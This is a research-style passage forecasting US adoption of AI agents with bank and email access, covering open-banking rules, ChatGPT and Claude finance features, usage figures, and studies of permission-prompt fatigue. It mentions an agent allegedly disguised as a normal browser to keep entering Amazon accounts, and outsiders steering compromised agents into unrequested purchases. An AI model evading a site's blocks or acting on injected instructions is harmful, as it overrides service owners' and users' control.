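Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010, gives Americans a right to their own financial data. The CFPB finished the rule implementing it only in October 2024. The Congressional Research Service's *Access to Consumer Financial Data* explains that banks with at least $850 million in assets would have had to supply 24 months of transactions to any company the customer authorised. Reg Report's *Final rule mandates no charge for transferring personal financial data* (2024) noted that they couldn't charge for this. The largest banks were due to comply in April 2026.

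The ban on fees has not come into force. Banks sued, and the CFPB, under new leadership, began reconsidering the rule in August 2025. A court suspended the compliance dates on 29 October (CFPB's *Personal financial data rights*). In January 2026 the agency dropped its plan for a quick interim rule in favor of the full process with public comment (CU Times' *CFPB Shifts to Full Rulemaking for Section 1033 Rewrite*, 2026). By August 2026 it had sent a new proposal to the White House for review, usually one of the last steps before publication (Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Sends New Section 1033 Open Banking Proposal to OIRA for Review*, 2026).

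PYMNTS's *CFPB Open Banking Rewrite Could Put Data-Access Fees at Center* (2026) reported that the CFPB was moving to lift the ban on data-access fees. *CFPB's open-banking plan likely to ignite new legal battle* (Berry, 2026) reported that experts expected either the banks or the app companies to sue, depending on the terms. JPMorgan Chase had already announced a new agreement with Plaid in September 2025 that included payment for data.

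Fees could affect agents more than payment apps, because agents may need fresh data much more often. Suppose a bank charged half a cent per request. An app that checked an account once before a payment would owe half a cent. An agent that refreshed the same account four times a day would owe $7.30 a year, or $36.50 for a customer with five accounts. A company could easily absorb that for a customer paying $20 a month but might limit bank connections for free users. A forecast for all adults should therefore allow for slower growth if per-request fees become normal.

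High fees might also push companies back towards methods that avoid the banks' APIs. An agent working in the customer's browser can read the same balances from the bank's website without paying the fees. Browser access usually isn't limited in scope, so fees meant to cover the cost of safer connections could encourage riskier ones.

### Using the figures for AI agents

Aggregator adoption is a reasonable check on forecasts for read-only bank connections. The CFPB's estimate of how many people had connected an account to any app or service, 25 years after the aggregator Yodlee began, was below half of US adults. A forecast that half will have connected one to an agent by 2028 would exceed that. Reaching that level would probably require a strong default, such as banks turning on agents in their own apps, which wouldn't need an aggregator.

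UK data connections are a better guide to growth rates than total UK connections, because the total includes people who paid a shop without giving anyone continuing access to their transactions. Data connections grew by about a million a year between early 2022 and mid-2025, or just under two a year for every 100 adults. Total connections grew about three times as fast. The lower rate suits a forecast for an agent that asks people to connect a bank so it can answer questions about their money. A forecast for an agent that asks during a loan application or a purchase could reasonably use a higher rate.

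The early years of financial aggregation are a poor guide to how quickly people will give agents access to their accounts. Yodlee and Plaid had to build connections to thousands of banks, and customers had to get used to linking their accounts. Agents can use the connections that already exist. *What ChatGPT's new experience signals for digital finance* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Plaid's network already covered more than 12,000 institutions when ChatGPT began using it. Many customers have also linked a bank account before. They still have to agree to the new connection, because linking a bank account to Venmo doesn't give an agent access to that account.

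Australia's figures help estimate how many people who have ever connected an account are still connected. About 404,000 data-sharing arrangements were active at some point in 2023, and 51% lapsed or ended during the year when the customer revoked consent. The average arrangement lasted five months. Accenture thought weak or unrenewed services were more likely causes than one-off uses such as loans. If half of those who connect an agent later drop out, the survey formula's high case falls from 35% take-up to 17.5%. Half is probably too high for US bank connections, because some never need renewing, but it may be about right for the share of people who stop using the agent.

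None of this is strong evidence about agents that act without asking. The nearest equivalent is the UK's variable recurring payments, in which a customer approves limits once and a company then moves money within them. OBL recorded 4.26 million in July 2025 and 7.73 million in June 2026, about a fifth of all open banking payments. The June payments were all "sweeping", or transfers between a person's own accounts, and one customer can account for dozens of them. These payments show that people will accept automatic transfers under narrow rules, but not what share of people would let software choose what to buy or whom to pay.

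## Agent products on offer and how many people use them

Companies that sell AI agents announce user numbers every few weeks, so there is now a short record of agent adoption. The numbers show fast growth from a small base. But they count people who use an agent, many of whom may never have given one access to an account.

### What people can connect in late 2026

OpenAI opened ChatGPT's finance page, the one Dana used, to US subscribers on its Pro plan in May 2026, to Plus subscribers in June, and to people on the Free and Go plans in October. Before October, most Americans who used ChatGPT couldn't connect a bank account this way. Quartz (2026) listed Schwab, Fidelity and Robinhood among the institutions the page covers.

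Anthropic followed on 5 November with a similar feature for Claude, which the company describes in *Introducing Personal Finance in Claude* (2026) as a way to get answers about money from connected accounts. The beta is rolling out gradually to US subscribers on the Pro, Max and Ultra plans. Free, Team and Enterprise users can't join, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Opens Claude Personal Finance Beta to U.S. Subscribers* (2026). Like ChatGPT's version, it connects through Plaid and is read only. Claude can see balances, credit limits and up to two years of transactions, but not investment holdings, according to Keverenge's *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking* (2026). Anthropic says it won't train its models on conversations in the finance hub, while OpenAI applies the user's overall ChatGPT training setting.

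Smaller companies offer connections too. EMARKETER's *Perplexity expands sources of personal financial data for AI analysis* reported that Perplexity, an AI search company, links checking, savings, card and loan accounts to its agent Computer, also through Plaid. Era sells a finance connector that works inside Claude, and advertises "automated actions" as well as analysis. A Claude user could therefore have a read-only connection from Anthropic and a more powerful one from another company, and a survey covering only Anthropic's feature would miss the second.

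The three largest providers also offer access to email, files and websites:

| Provider | Money | Email and files | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Read-only bank, card and investment data | Gmail, iCloud Mail, Google Drive, Slack | Remote browser, Chrome extension, Atlas browser |
| Anthropic (Claude) | Read-only bank and card data | Google Workspace and Microsoft 365 | Chrome extension |
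| Google (Gemini) | Spending data in Google Wallet | Gmail and Google Drive | Gemini in Chrome |

Unlike the other two companies, Google already runs the inbox. A Gmail user who wants help from Claude has to give an outside company permission, whereas Google can offer Gemini inside Gmail. In 2026 it launched Gemini Spark, an always-on assistant that takes instructions by email. Google is the company best placed to make an agent the default for hundreds of millions of inboxes, so a forecast for inboxes depends heavily on which agent features Google turns on.

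### The missing count of connected accounts

None of these companies appears to have published how many people have connected a bank account or an inbox. When OpenAI launched its finance page, it said that more than 200 million people ask ChatGPT about budgeting, investments and similar subjects each month. They can ask these questions without connecting an account, and most of them probably live outside the US, where the feature isn't available.

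Market research in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026) put Claude's share of consumers using AI for money management at 4%, up from 3%, compared with 15% for ChatGPT. These figures help in judging which company's finance feature more people will be willing to use. They also don't show how many of those people will connect an account.

Plaid could supply much of the missing data, at least for US bank accounts, since ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all connect through it. A total from Plaid, with duplicates removed, would be more useful to a forecaster than any other user count in this section. For now, the best direct evidence is the FCA's survey, in which about 2% of people reported giving AI ongoing access.

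### ChatGPT Agent's rise and fall

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It worked in a virtual browser and could do tasks such as building a financial model or buying the ingredients for a dinner party. The Information, citing one unnamed person who knew about the project, reported that the agent's use peaked around launch at 4 million weekly users on paid plans, about 11% of the 35 million paying users active each week. A few months later, the number had fallen below 1 million.

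The product also missed an internal goal of reaching 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users. The size of the miss depends on whether the goal covered all users or only paying ones. ChatGPT had 680 million weekly users at the time, so 10% would have been 68 million people, nearly twice the number who paid. ChatGPT Agent peaked at 0.6% of all weekly users. If the goal covered only paying users, the product beat it at launch and then fell to under 3%.

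People didn't know what to do with a general-purpose agent, according to The Information's source. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Agent reportedly lost 75% of its users* added that the product had problems with speed, reliability and security, and that its name was confusing because other parts of ChatGPT could already browse the web and run code. OpenAI turned to narrower agents, such as one that researches products for shoppers.

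Of these explanations, only the security problems have much to do with trust. The collapse is better evidence that people drop an agent they can't find a use for than that they refuse to let one act. Some of the lost users may also have moved to other ChatGPT features that did the same work, so agent use may have fallen less than use of this product.

### Codex and ChatGPT Work

OpenAI first released its Codex agent in April 2025 as a tool for programmers. Codex writes and tests software, but people also use it to analyse data and draft documents. ChatGPT Work, launched on 9 July 2026, does similar work for people who don't program. It connects to services such as Slack and Google Drive, runs tasks on a schedule and can operate programs on the user's computer.

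OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026) reported more than 5 million weekly Codex users in early June, up more than sixfold since February, which puts the February figure at about 800,000 at most. Neowin's *OpenAI's Codex hits 4 million weekly active users* reported growth from 3 million to 4 million in two weeks that spring. The July counts are from The Next Web's *OpenAI’s agents hit 10 million users as ChatGPT Work push accelerates* (2026), and the September count is from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), a Chinese report on OpenAI's developer conference.

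| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI counted | Weekly users |
|---|---|---|
| February | Codex | About 0.8 million at most |
| April | Codex | 4 million |
| End of May | Codex | 5 million |
| 12 July | Codex | 6 million |
| 21 July | Codex and ChatGPT Work | 10 million |
| 29 September | Codex and ChatGPT Work | Over 35 million |

By late September, ChatGPT as a whole had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, so about 3% of them were using one of the two agents. In July the share had been about 1%. (The 35 million agent users have no connection with the 35 million paying users of 2025. The numbers just happen to match.)

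Codex took about six weeks to grow from 5 million to 6 million users. The total then rose by 4 million in nine days, after OpenAI added a second product, ChatGPT Work, to the count and released GPT-5.6, the model that runs it. The Next Web reports that Codex alone had roughly 8 million users in mid-July. If that is right, Codex's own growth sped up sharply that month, but the count came so soon after ChatGPT Work launched that it may include some of that product's users.

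### What OpenAI's records show about who uses agents

The best evidence on who uses agents comes from OpenAI's own logs, which don't depend on anyone's memory. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers everyone who had been active on ChatGPT or Codex in the previous 28 days. It reports what share of these people had used Codex at least once, and what share of the two products' generated text came from Codex. Text is measured in "output tokens", the small fragments in which a model writes, which are unrelated to access tokens.

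| Type of account, June 2026 | Active users who used Codex | Output tokens from Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | Fewer than 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisational | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The right-hand column would be badly misleading in a forecast of how many people delegate. Codex produced about a sixth of the text on personal accounts only because a very small group used it intensively. A delegation rate counts each of those heavy users once, the same as someone who tried Codex for ten minutes.

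Organisations adopted Codex quickly. Their share was just above 0% in August 2025, according to Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026). Johnston and colleagues argue that such large differences between groups with access to the same models must come partly from the groups' circumstances, such as whether the agent can reach the relevant files, what managers expect and who checks the results. That is plausible, though people who program for a living are also more likely to have an organisational account and to want Codex.

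OpenAI's staff face almost no obstacles to using Codex, since they have no usage limits and know the product well. In January 2026 the legal and recruiting teams hardly used it. By early April it was generating about 20% of their output, and within another month about 75%. The Next Web objected that the study doesn't address whether OpenAI encourages its employees to use Codex. Johnston and colleagues do mention a company-wide effort with training sessions, but few households will get training in delegating their email, so the staff figures are still a poor guide to adoption elsewhere.

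### Using an agent without giving it an account

A student who asks Codex to fix a program in a folder on her laptop is using an agent, but she may not be giving it access to her accounts with other services. The same goes for someone who uploads a spreadsheet to ChatGPT Work and asks for charts. OpenAI includes both people in its weekly count, but neither use counts toward the delegation rate.

The share of turns that use external tools comes closer to measuring access, but it has problems. In the week before 11 June, 60.3% of Codex turns (a turn is one request and the agent's work on it) used at least one external tool, compared with 21.9% of ChatGPT turns. These tools include web browsing and running code, neither of which requires an account. The percentages also count turns rather than people, so heavy users influence them far more.

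Johnston and colleagues also measured the use of "skills", which are reusable instructions for a particular job. About a quarter of weekly Codex users on personal accounts used one. Some skills work with a connected service such as Google Drive, but others only generate images or handle PDFs.

The closest measure of account access is the use of plugins, which can bundle skills with connections to outside apps. OpenAI's *How enterprises put AI to work* reports that 9% of active users at typical firms use a plugin each week, compared with 21% at the firms that use AI most. These figures overcount access by including some plugins that don't open an account, and undercount it by leaving out people who connected an app earlier but didn't use it that week. They also describe work accounts, where the employer owns the data and bears much of the risk, so they are a poor guide to how many people would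 connect their own inbox.

Usage counts can also understate how many people have given agents access to their accounts. If Dana doesn't open ChatGPT for a month, she drops out of the weekly count, but her Gmail connection still works. Suppose a fifth of the 3 million people who stopped using ChatGPT Agent weekly left an account connected. The agent would still have access to the accounts of 600,000 people who appear in no usage figure, at a time when it had fewer than 1 million weekly users. The fifth is invented, but a forecaster interested in risk needs an estimate of the real share.

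### Limits set by retailers

A service may refuse to deal with an agent even when the customer has given it access. Amazon has gone furthest, suing Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose built-in agent could sign in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon said that Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and continued after Amazon told it to stop. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the same rights as the customer, and accused Amazon of protecting its advertising business.

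In March 2026 a federal judge in California temporarily ordered Perplexity, at Amazon's request, to keep Comet's agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered these accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. If her reasoning prevails, any website that requires a login could shut out agents by telling their makers to stay away, but if Perplexity's prevails, retailers will have to rely on technical barriers.

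eBay changed its user agreement in February 2026 to ban unapproved "buy-for-me" agents, while Etsy and Walmart agreed in 2025 to sell through ChatGPT. A retailer might block agents to protect its direct relationship with customers, or allow them in the hope of taking customers from Amazon.

These decisions can change a delegation rate overnight. If Amazon blocks an agent, everyone who had left it signed in to Amazon stops counting as connected, even though none of them changed their mind. A forecast about shopping accounts therefore needs a separate probability that the largest retailers will allow outside agents on the date being forecast, and that probability should reflect the current status of the Amazon case.

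Blocking matters less for bank data and email. Banks already supply data through Plaid, and Google has a process for approving apps that read Gmail. Keverenge noted that Bank of America has warned customers not to share their banking passwords with AI assistants. A Plaid connection doesn't require customers to give the assistant their password.

### Limits set by employers

Employers decide what their staff can connect at work. Administrators of ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans can restrict which tools ChatGPT Work may use, cap spending and review what it has done. An employee who is willing to connect her work email may not have the option. Another may use a connection that the company has already approved for everyone because her manager expects her to.

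Workplace figures therefore mix the choices of employers and employees. A forecast about personal accounts should exclude workplace connections, as the sample question about personal inboxes did. But a forecast of how many inboxes a compromised agent could reach should include them, and one administrator's decision may matter more than thousands of individual ones.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

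If Dana stores a credit card with a shopping agent, asks it for running shoes, and it orders the wrong size, the sale is probably binding and her best hope is the shop's returns policy. In nearly every US state, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act allows software to form a contract for a person, even if nobody reviewed the purchase.

Federal law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50. However, use is "unauthorised" only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority, and Dana did authorise the agent to buy shoes. Debit cards come under a different rule, Regulation E. If a customer gives someone her card or code, the bank can generally treat that person's payments as authorised until she tells the bank to stop accepting them.

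The case is harder if a compromised agent buys something Dana never asked for. She could argue that the real buyer was the outsider who steered the agent, and who had no authority. The card issuer could answer that she gave the agent her card and that the order looked like any other. Both rules were written for cases where a person borrows the card, so it is hard to say who would win. AI companies usually limit their liability in their terms of service, which leaves the customer, the card issuer and the shop to argue over the loss.

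This uncertainty should slow the adoption of agents that make payments more than that of agents that only read, but perhaps not by much. The FCA's survey showed that many people who use AI for personal finance already count on redress that doesn't exist. A firm promise from a card network or an AI company to refund agents' mistakes would be a better reason to raise a forecast than this uncertainty is to lower one, because it would protect users from losses and give the company something to advertise.

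### How to read a usage series

Weekly user counts combine people who only tried a product with people who kept using it. ChatGPT Agent's weekly users fell from 4 million to under 1 million, so fewer than a quarter of its peak users could still have been using it weekly at the later count. The fraction was probably smaller, since some of the later users must have been new. While a product is growing, new users can offset those who leave, so the 35 million users counted in September 2026 could include many who tried ChatGPT Work once that week and never returned. The share of July's new users who were still active in October would be a better statistic, but OpenAI's announcements don't include it.

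Usage figures also depend on the length of the counting period. Someone who has an agent check her subscriptions on the first of each month appears in every 28-day count but in only about one weekly count in four. Most people may well manage their money monthly, in which case weekly figures will understate how many use finance agents. The study's "fewer than 1%" is not directly comparable with September's 3%, because the first is a 28-day figure for Codex on personal accounts and the second is a weekly figure for two products on all types of account.

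OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that the number of non-developers using Codex on personal accounts rose 137-fold between August 2025 and early June 2026. Even after that growth, Codex had reached fewer than 1% of active personal users.

When a company renames a product, merges it with another or opens it to more people, a forecaster should mark a break in the series and measure growth separately before and after it. OpenAI's agent count has one break in July 2026, when ChatGPT Work joined Codex, and could soon have another, because OpenAI has since launched Dots, an agent that works across apps and uses both products. In a trend fitted from February to September, the merger would look like growing enthusiasm. Any count of bank accounts connected to the finance page would have breaks in June and October, when OpenAI opened the page to new groups of users. If OpenAI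 ever publishes such a count, a jump between September and December 2026 could be entirely due to Free and Go users getting their first chance to connect.

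## How permissions widen after the first connection

A count of first connections records only what people allowed on the day they connected. Suppose Dana told ChatGPT in May to ask before sending any email. By December she may have told it to stop asking, OpenAI may have given it new ways to use her mailbox, and two other apps she tried in June may still have working tokens. A forecast based on first connections will miss all of this and understate how much access agents have.

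### Experience and automatic approval

The largest body of data on how permission habits change comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers. Until August 2026, it asked before each action by default, but users could turn on automatic approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that, among people who signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

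Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but many interruptions had nothing to do with danger. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People also can't interrupt an agent they aren't watching, such as one that answers email overnight.

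*SWE-chat* (2026) reports a lower interruption rate for Claude Code in real coding sessions, between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns. It compares styles of coding rather than levels of experience, so it can't confirm or refute the rise Anthropic found.

Some of the increase in automatic approval may occur because the users who stay differ from those who leave. A person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750 between September and February, and such frequent users may have wanted automation from the start. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test because it follows the same people over time, covering 400 programmers and 11,429 of their reviews of code written by AI agents. The programmers approved 27.9% of the code in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on particular lines fell by 22%.

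Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. But Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, and if it improved, approving more of it was sensible. Only 52% of reviewers became more approving of the agents' code, and 28% became less so.

In the invented town with 80 connected inboxes, 20 people let the agent send mail on its own, which is 2% of all adults. If that group doubled, as automatic approval did in Claude Code, the rate would reach 4% even if nobody else connected an inbox. Email users may widen permissions less than programmers did, though, because programmers can usually undo an agent's mistakes, while an email can't be unsent once a client has read it.

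### Prompts that people stop reading

People who keep their approval prompts don't necessarily read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests are probably harmless and a careful person would approve them too. But the difference between the two figures suggests that people think about a whole plan and click through the individual steps.

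Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, a request to run a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the results to justify replacing the prompts with automated checks. Even if real users refused three times as often, most would still have approved the command.

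Tired users also create standing permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Consumer products make this even easier. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT's approval card may include a button that approves the current action and all future low-risk actions on the same account. Someone who wants one email filed can move to a higher permission level by clicking it.

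For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests, then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. They recruited participants through professional contacts, social media and Reddit, so the sample isn't representative. Of the 107, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reviewing requests defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

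The 47.7% is hard to reconcile with the testers' results. People probably overestimate how carefully they read, as they did with an earlier kind of permission prompt. In 2011, just before a user installed an app, Android phones listed everything the app could access, and the user had to accept the whole list or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and watched another 25 install apps on their own phones. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions during an installation, and 42% of the people in the lab didn't know the list existed. Only 3% of survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant. Yet most respondents claimed to have cancelled at least one installation because of the permissions. In the lab, where the researchers asked for details, 20% could describe such a case.

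As with the Android list, Dana had to accept everything or give up when she connected Gmail. Few people in her position are likely to know whether they have let an agent send mail or only read it. Many of their answers to a survey question about permission level will therefore be guesses.

### Sharing data the agent doesn't need

Once people have an agent, they agree to most of what it asks for, including things it doesn't need. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 Americans through Prolific and removed two for invalid answers. Each participant imagined training a personal assistant and made 20 decisions about sharing data with it. They could answer "always share", "yes, but ask me next time", "no, but ask me next time" or "never share".

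In five of the 20 decisions, the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't require. Participants had separately picked out the data they thought it would need. When they wrongly believed the unnecessary data was needed, they shared it 78.2% of the time. When they correctly judged it unnecessary, they still shared it in about 38% of cases, and in 17% they chose "always share". They did this even though every question warned them that the agent might ask for too much, and Wu and colleagues had first asked about their privacy concerns to make them more cautious. However, the data was imaginary, so participants risked nothing by sharing it.

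Finance had the lowest rate of "always share" answers, at 22.2%, and entertainment the highest, at 55.6%. When the task needed the data, answers for email and banking were similar. In work tasks that used email, 28% of answers were "always share" and 54% allowed sharing for that occasion. For banking, the figures were 25% and 51%.

Practitioners in Salerno's study were much stricter. 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to their email or other personal information, while about 10% of the answers for work email in Wu's study were "never share". The difference is probably due to the setting, since a coding agent seldom has a reason to open someone's mail, while Wu's participants were considering a task that required it. As with the FCA's questions, people refuse access more readily when asked about it in general than when it has a stated purpose. The strict answers are a fair guide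 to who will connect an inbox to a coding agent, but a poor one to what people will approve when an assistant asks in the middle of a task.

Wu's team also built a system to make these decisions for people, based on their own earlier answers and those of similar users. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly, and 66.9% when it had no record of a person's earlier choices. If an agent company adopted such a system, an agent's access could grow without the user clicking anything. The system would also learn from approvals people gave out of fatigue, and Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences.

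### Regret after an email

Some experiences make people want more control. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer science students at Virginia Tech use OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. The students had all used ChatGPT but had little experience of delegating to agents. In sessions of about 45 minutes, they used OpenClaw for five tasks:

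- finding a tuition deadline in a folder of documents
- writing and sending an email to a professor
- comparing three internship offers
- planning a two-day schedule
- checking that an assignment was ready to submit.

The documents were invented and the email account was a test account. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

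Students trusted OpenClaw least with the email, giving an average rating of 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. Their wish for approval was also highest for the email, at 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. OpenClaw had sent the message without showing it to them first, and all 20 students named this as the riskiest part of the task, though most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", meaning that people regret letting the agent act even though it did the job competently. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email but still expected a chance to review it.

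The students also rated the email task as less successful than the others, so the agent's weaker work may explain part of the drop in trust. The study ended the same day, so it can't show whether regret lasts. The programmers in Anthropic's data started with approval prompts and gradually turned them off. An email user might do the same after a few dozen good messages, or might keep approving each one because a single bad message to a boss would outweigh the time saved.

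The study gives a reason to forecast permission to send email separately from permission for other inbox tasks. None of the students ruled out using the agent again, but they were somewhat hesitant to connect real personal accounts (3.85 out of 5). People like them may let an agent search and sort their mail freely but still want to approve each message before it is sent.

### New powers in old connections

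An agent's access can also widen because a company changes the product. ChatGPT and Claude reach outside services through connectors. Each connector gives the model a set of tools, such as one for searching files and another for deleting them. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026. PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if the changes look frequent and alarming. The nine-minute figure is based on changes ranging from new powers to reworded tool descriptions.

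The changes that matter most for permission levels were much rarer. Over the six weeks, 21 read-only connectors gained tools for creating, editing or deleting content, and 12 individual read-only tools gained the ability to write. Connectors also requested 86 new permission scopes, though Slack, Brex and Dropbox seem to account for about two-thirds of them.

The 21 connectors that gained write tools are fewer than 1% of all those tracked, but nearer 1.4% of those that were read-only, since 38% of ChatGPT's connectors and 54% of Claude's could already write when tracking began. At that pace, more than a tenth of read-only connectors would gain write tools within a year, though six weeks is a short period to extrapolate from, especially when ChatGPT's catalogue was nearly doubling. Counting connectors also understates how many people are affected when a popular service changes. Dropbox's connector,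 for example, went from 8 tools to 24, and the number that could write rose from 3 to 10.

PromptArmor says that users rarely receive a notice or a new request for consent. Whether they have to approve a new tool depends largely on what their existing token allows. If the tool needs a scope that the token lacks, it can't work until the user approves a new consent screen. OpenAI's *Updated Box, Notion, Linear, and Dropbox apps* fits this pattern, as it announced new write actions, warned that some existing connections might need reconnecting, and told administrators to re-authorise the new scopes where needed.

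A service doesn't ask the user for consent again when an agent gains a new tool that fits within the scope already granted, so a broader first permission allows more tools to be added this way. Dana's Gmail token already allows reading, composing and sending, so OpenAI could add a tool that unsubscribes her from newsletters by email without Google asking her anything.

Workplaces have a second check on new permissions. According to OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, for apps with action controls, approving a provider's scopes doesn't automatically make new actions available in ChatGPT. Administrators can enable all new actions, only those that read, or none, but some apps lack these controls. The check may be lighter for individuals. Wheelhouse, a service with its own Claude connector, tells existing users on its help page to press "Refresh tools list"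 to get new tools. They can then set a permission for each one.

Companies can also raise the permission level by changing a default. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made automated checks, rather than approval prompts, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Users who had already chosen another setting kept it. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. A change like this can move many people to the highest permission level in a week. Anyone forecasting how many inboxes an agent can send from without asking for approval should check whether such a default applies to connected email.

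### How old permissions add up

Most of these changes affect connections that already exist, so their total effect depends on how long connections last. People have to disconnect deliberately, because a stricter approval setting leaves the access token working. Even an employer's ban may leave old access in place. OpenAI lets companies restrict which apps people use, but the restriction doesn't automatically disconnect apps they have already connected.

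A simple calculation shows how connections accumulate:

access next year = this year's access × (1 − revocation rate) + new grants

Here the revocation rate is the share of existing grants that end during the year, whether the user cancels them or lets them lapse. Suppose a population starts with no grants and makes 5 new ones a year for every 100 people.

| Standing grants per 100 people | 10% revoked each year | 50% revoked each year |
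|---|---|---|
| After 1 year | 5 | 5 |
| After 2 years | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| After 5 years | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| After 10 years | 32.6 | 10.0 |
| Long run | 50 | 10 |

The total stops growing when the number of grants that end each year equals the number of new ones, so the long-run total is new grants each year divided by the yearly revocation rate. That gives 5 ÷ 0.10 = 50 grants at the lower rate and 5 ÷ 0.50 = 10 at the higher one. A count of new connections alone would be 5 a year in both cases.

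After two years the two columns differ by only two grants per 100 people, so a forecaster can't work out a young product's revocation rate from the total and needs data on how many people disconnect. Agent companies don't appear to publish that data. The earlier cases suggest a wide range. In the year after they learned of the breach, 2.3% of LastPass's British customers closed their accounts, while 51% of Australia's data-sharing arrangements ended during 2023.

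The formula counts grants rather than people. Someone who connects a bank and an inbox has made two grants, so we need to know how many grants each person has to convert the total to a delegation rate. The assumption of 5 new grants a year will also fail eventually, because keen users run out of accounts to connect and the remaining people are harder to persuade. Neither problem much affects a forecast one or two years ahead. For such a forecast, the first rows of the table matter more than the long-run figures, since at 10% revocation the total takes about 22 years to reach nine-tenths of its long-run level.

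Expiry rules may affect the revocation rate more than users' opinions do. Capital One sends customers a yearly renewal notice, and Chase doesn't appear to. Suppose both banks' customers sign up at the same rate and trust agents equally. If half of Capital One's connected customers let their access expire by ignoring the notice, and a tenth of Chase's disconnected on their own, Capital One would keep 50 of every 100 connections and Chase would keep 90.

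## Combining the evidence into a forecast

The forecast is for the share of US adults who will have a bank account or their main email account connected to an AI agent on 31 December 2028, and at what permission level. Two methods give separate estimates. One multiplies the proportions of people who complete each step towards connecting an account. The other assumes a maximum share of adults who will ever connect one and a speed of adoption, then uses the resulting curve to estimate the share on that date.

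The question needs three rules before anyone forecasts:

- An account counts if an agent could open it on that date without the person doing anything further.
- The permission level is the most permissive setting that any agent has for the account, whatever the underlying token would allow.
- An agent built into a phone or an email service counts if the person accepted a screen offering it, even one with the box already ticked. A feature that only summarises messages isn't an agent and doesn't count.

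If a company turns on an agent without showing users a permission screen, a forecast should count those users separately, because they haven't given access but their accounts are just as exposed.

### Multiplying the steps

delegation rate = share using an assistant × share of those offered a connection × share of those who connect × share of those who stay connected

Pollsters disagree even about how many people use an assistant. Ipsos' *Half of Americans report using AI services* (2026) put weekly use at 50% of Americans, while SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) put it at 65% of adults in May. Growth has been slow. Polling for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) found that the share using AI tools at least once or twice a week rose from 36.5% in early summer 2025 to 38.9% that November. PYMNTS Intelligence's *Beyond the Try* (2026) found that use of conversational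 assistants was largely flat between October and December. A reasonable middle estimate for weekly use at the end of 2028 is 65%, with a low of 55% and a high of 80%.

Nobody has published the share of users who have seen a serious offer to connect an account. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down ChatGPT messages by topic, age and region, but doesn't cover connections. For bank accounts, a share of half seems plausible, because ChatGPT's finance page has been open to free users in the US only since October 2026. The share should be higher for email, since Google can make the offer inside Gmail.

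The forecast for the share of AI users who connect a bank starts from their answers to the FCA's plain access question, to which 18% said yes, 19% were undecided and 63% said no. If half of those who said yes accept an offer, along with 15% of the undecided and 5% of those who said no, the share is 9 + 2.85 + 3.15 = 15%. Lower acceptance rates give about 7%, and higher ones about 28%.

No comparable survey covers access to email. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), 20% of Americans had used AI to write an email, another 23% would consider it and 52% would not. Many of the 43% who had used it or would consider it would probably still not give an agent access to their inbox. The middle estimate is that 18% of assistant users who see the offer will accept it, which takes the easier login into account.

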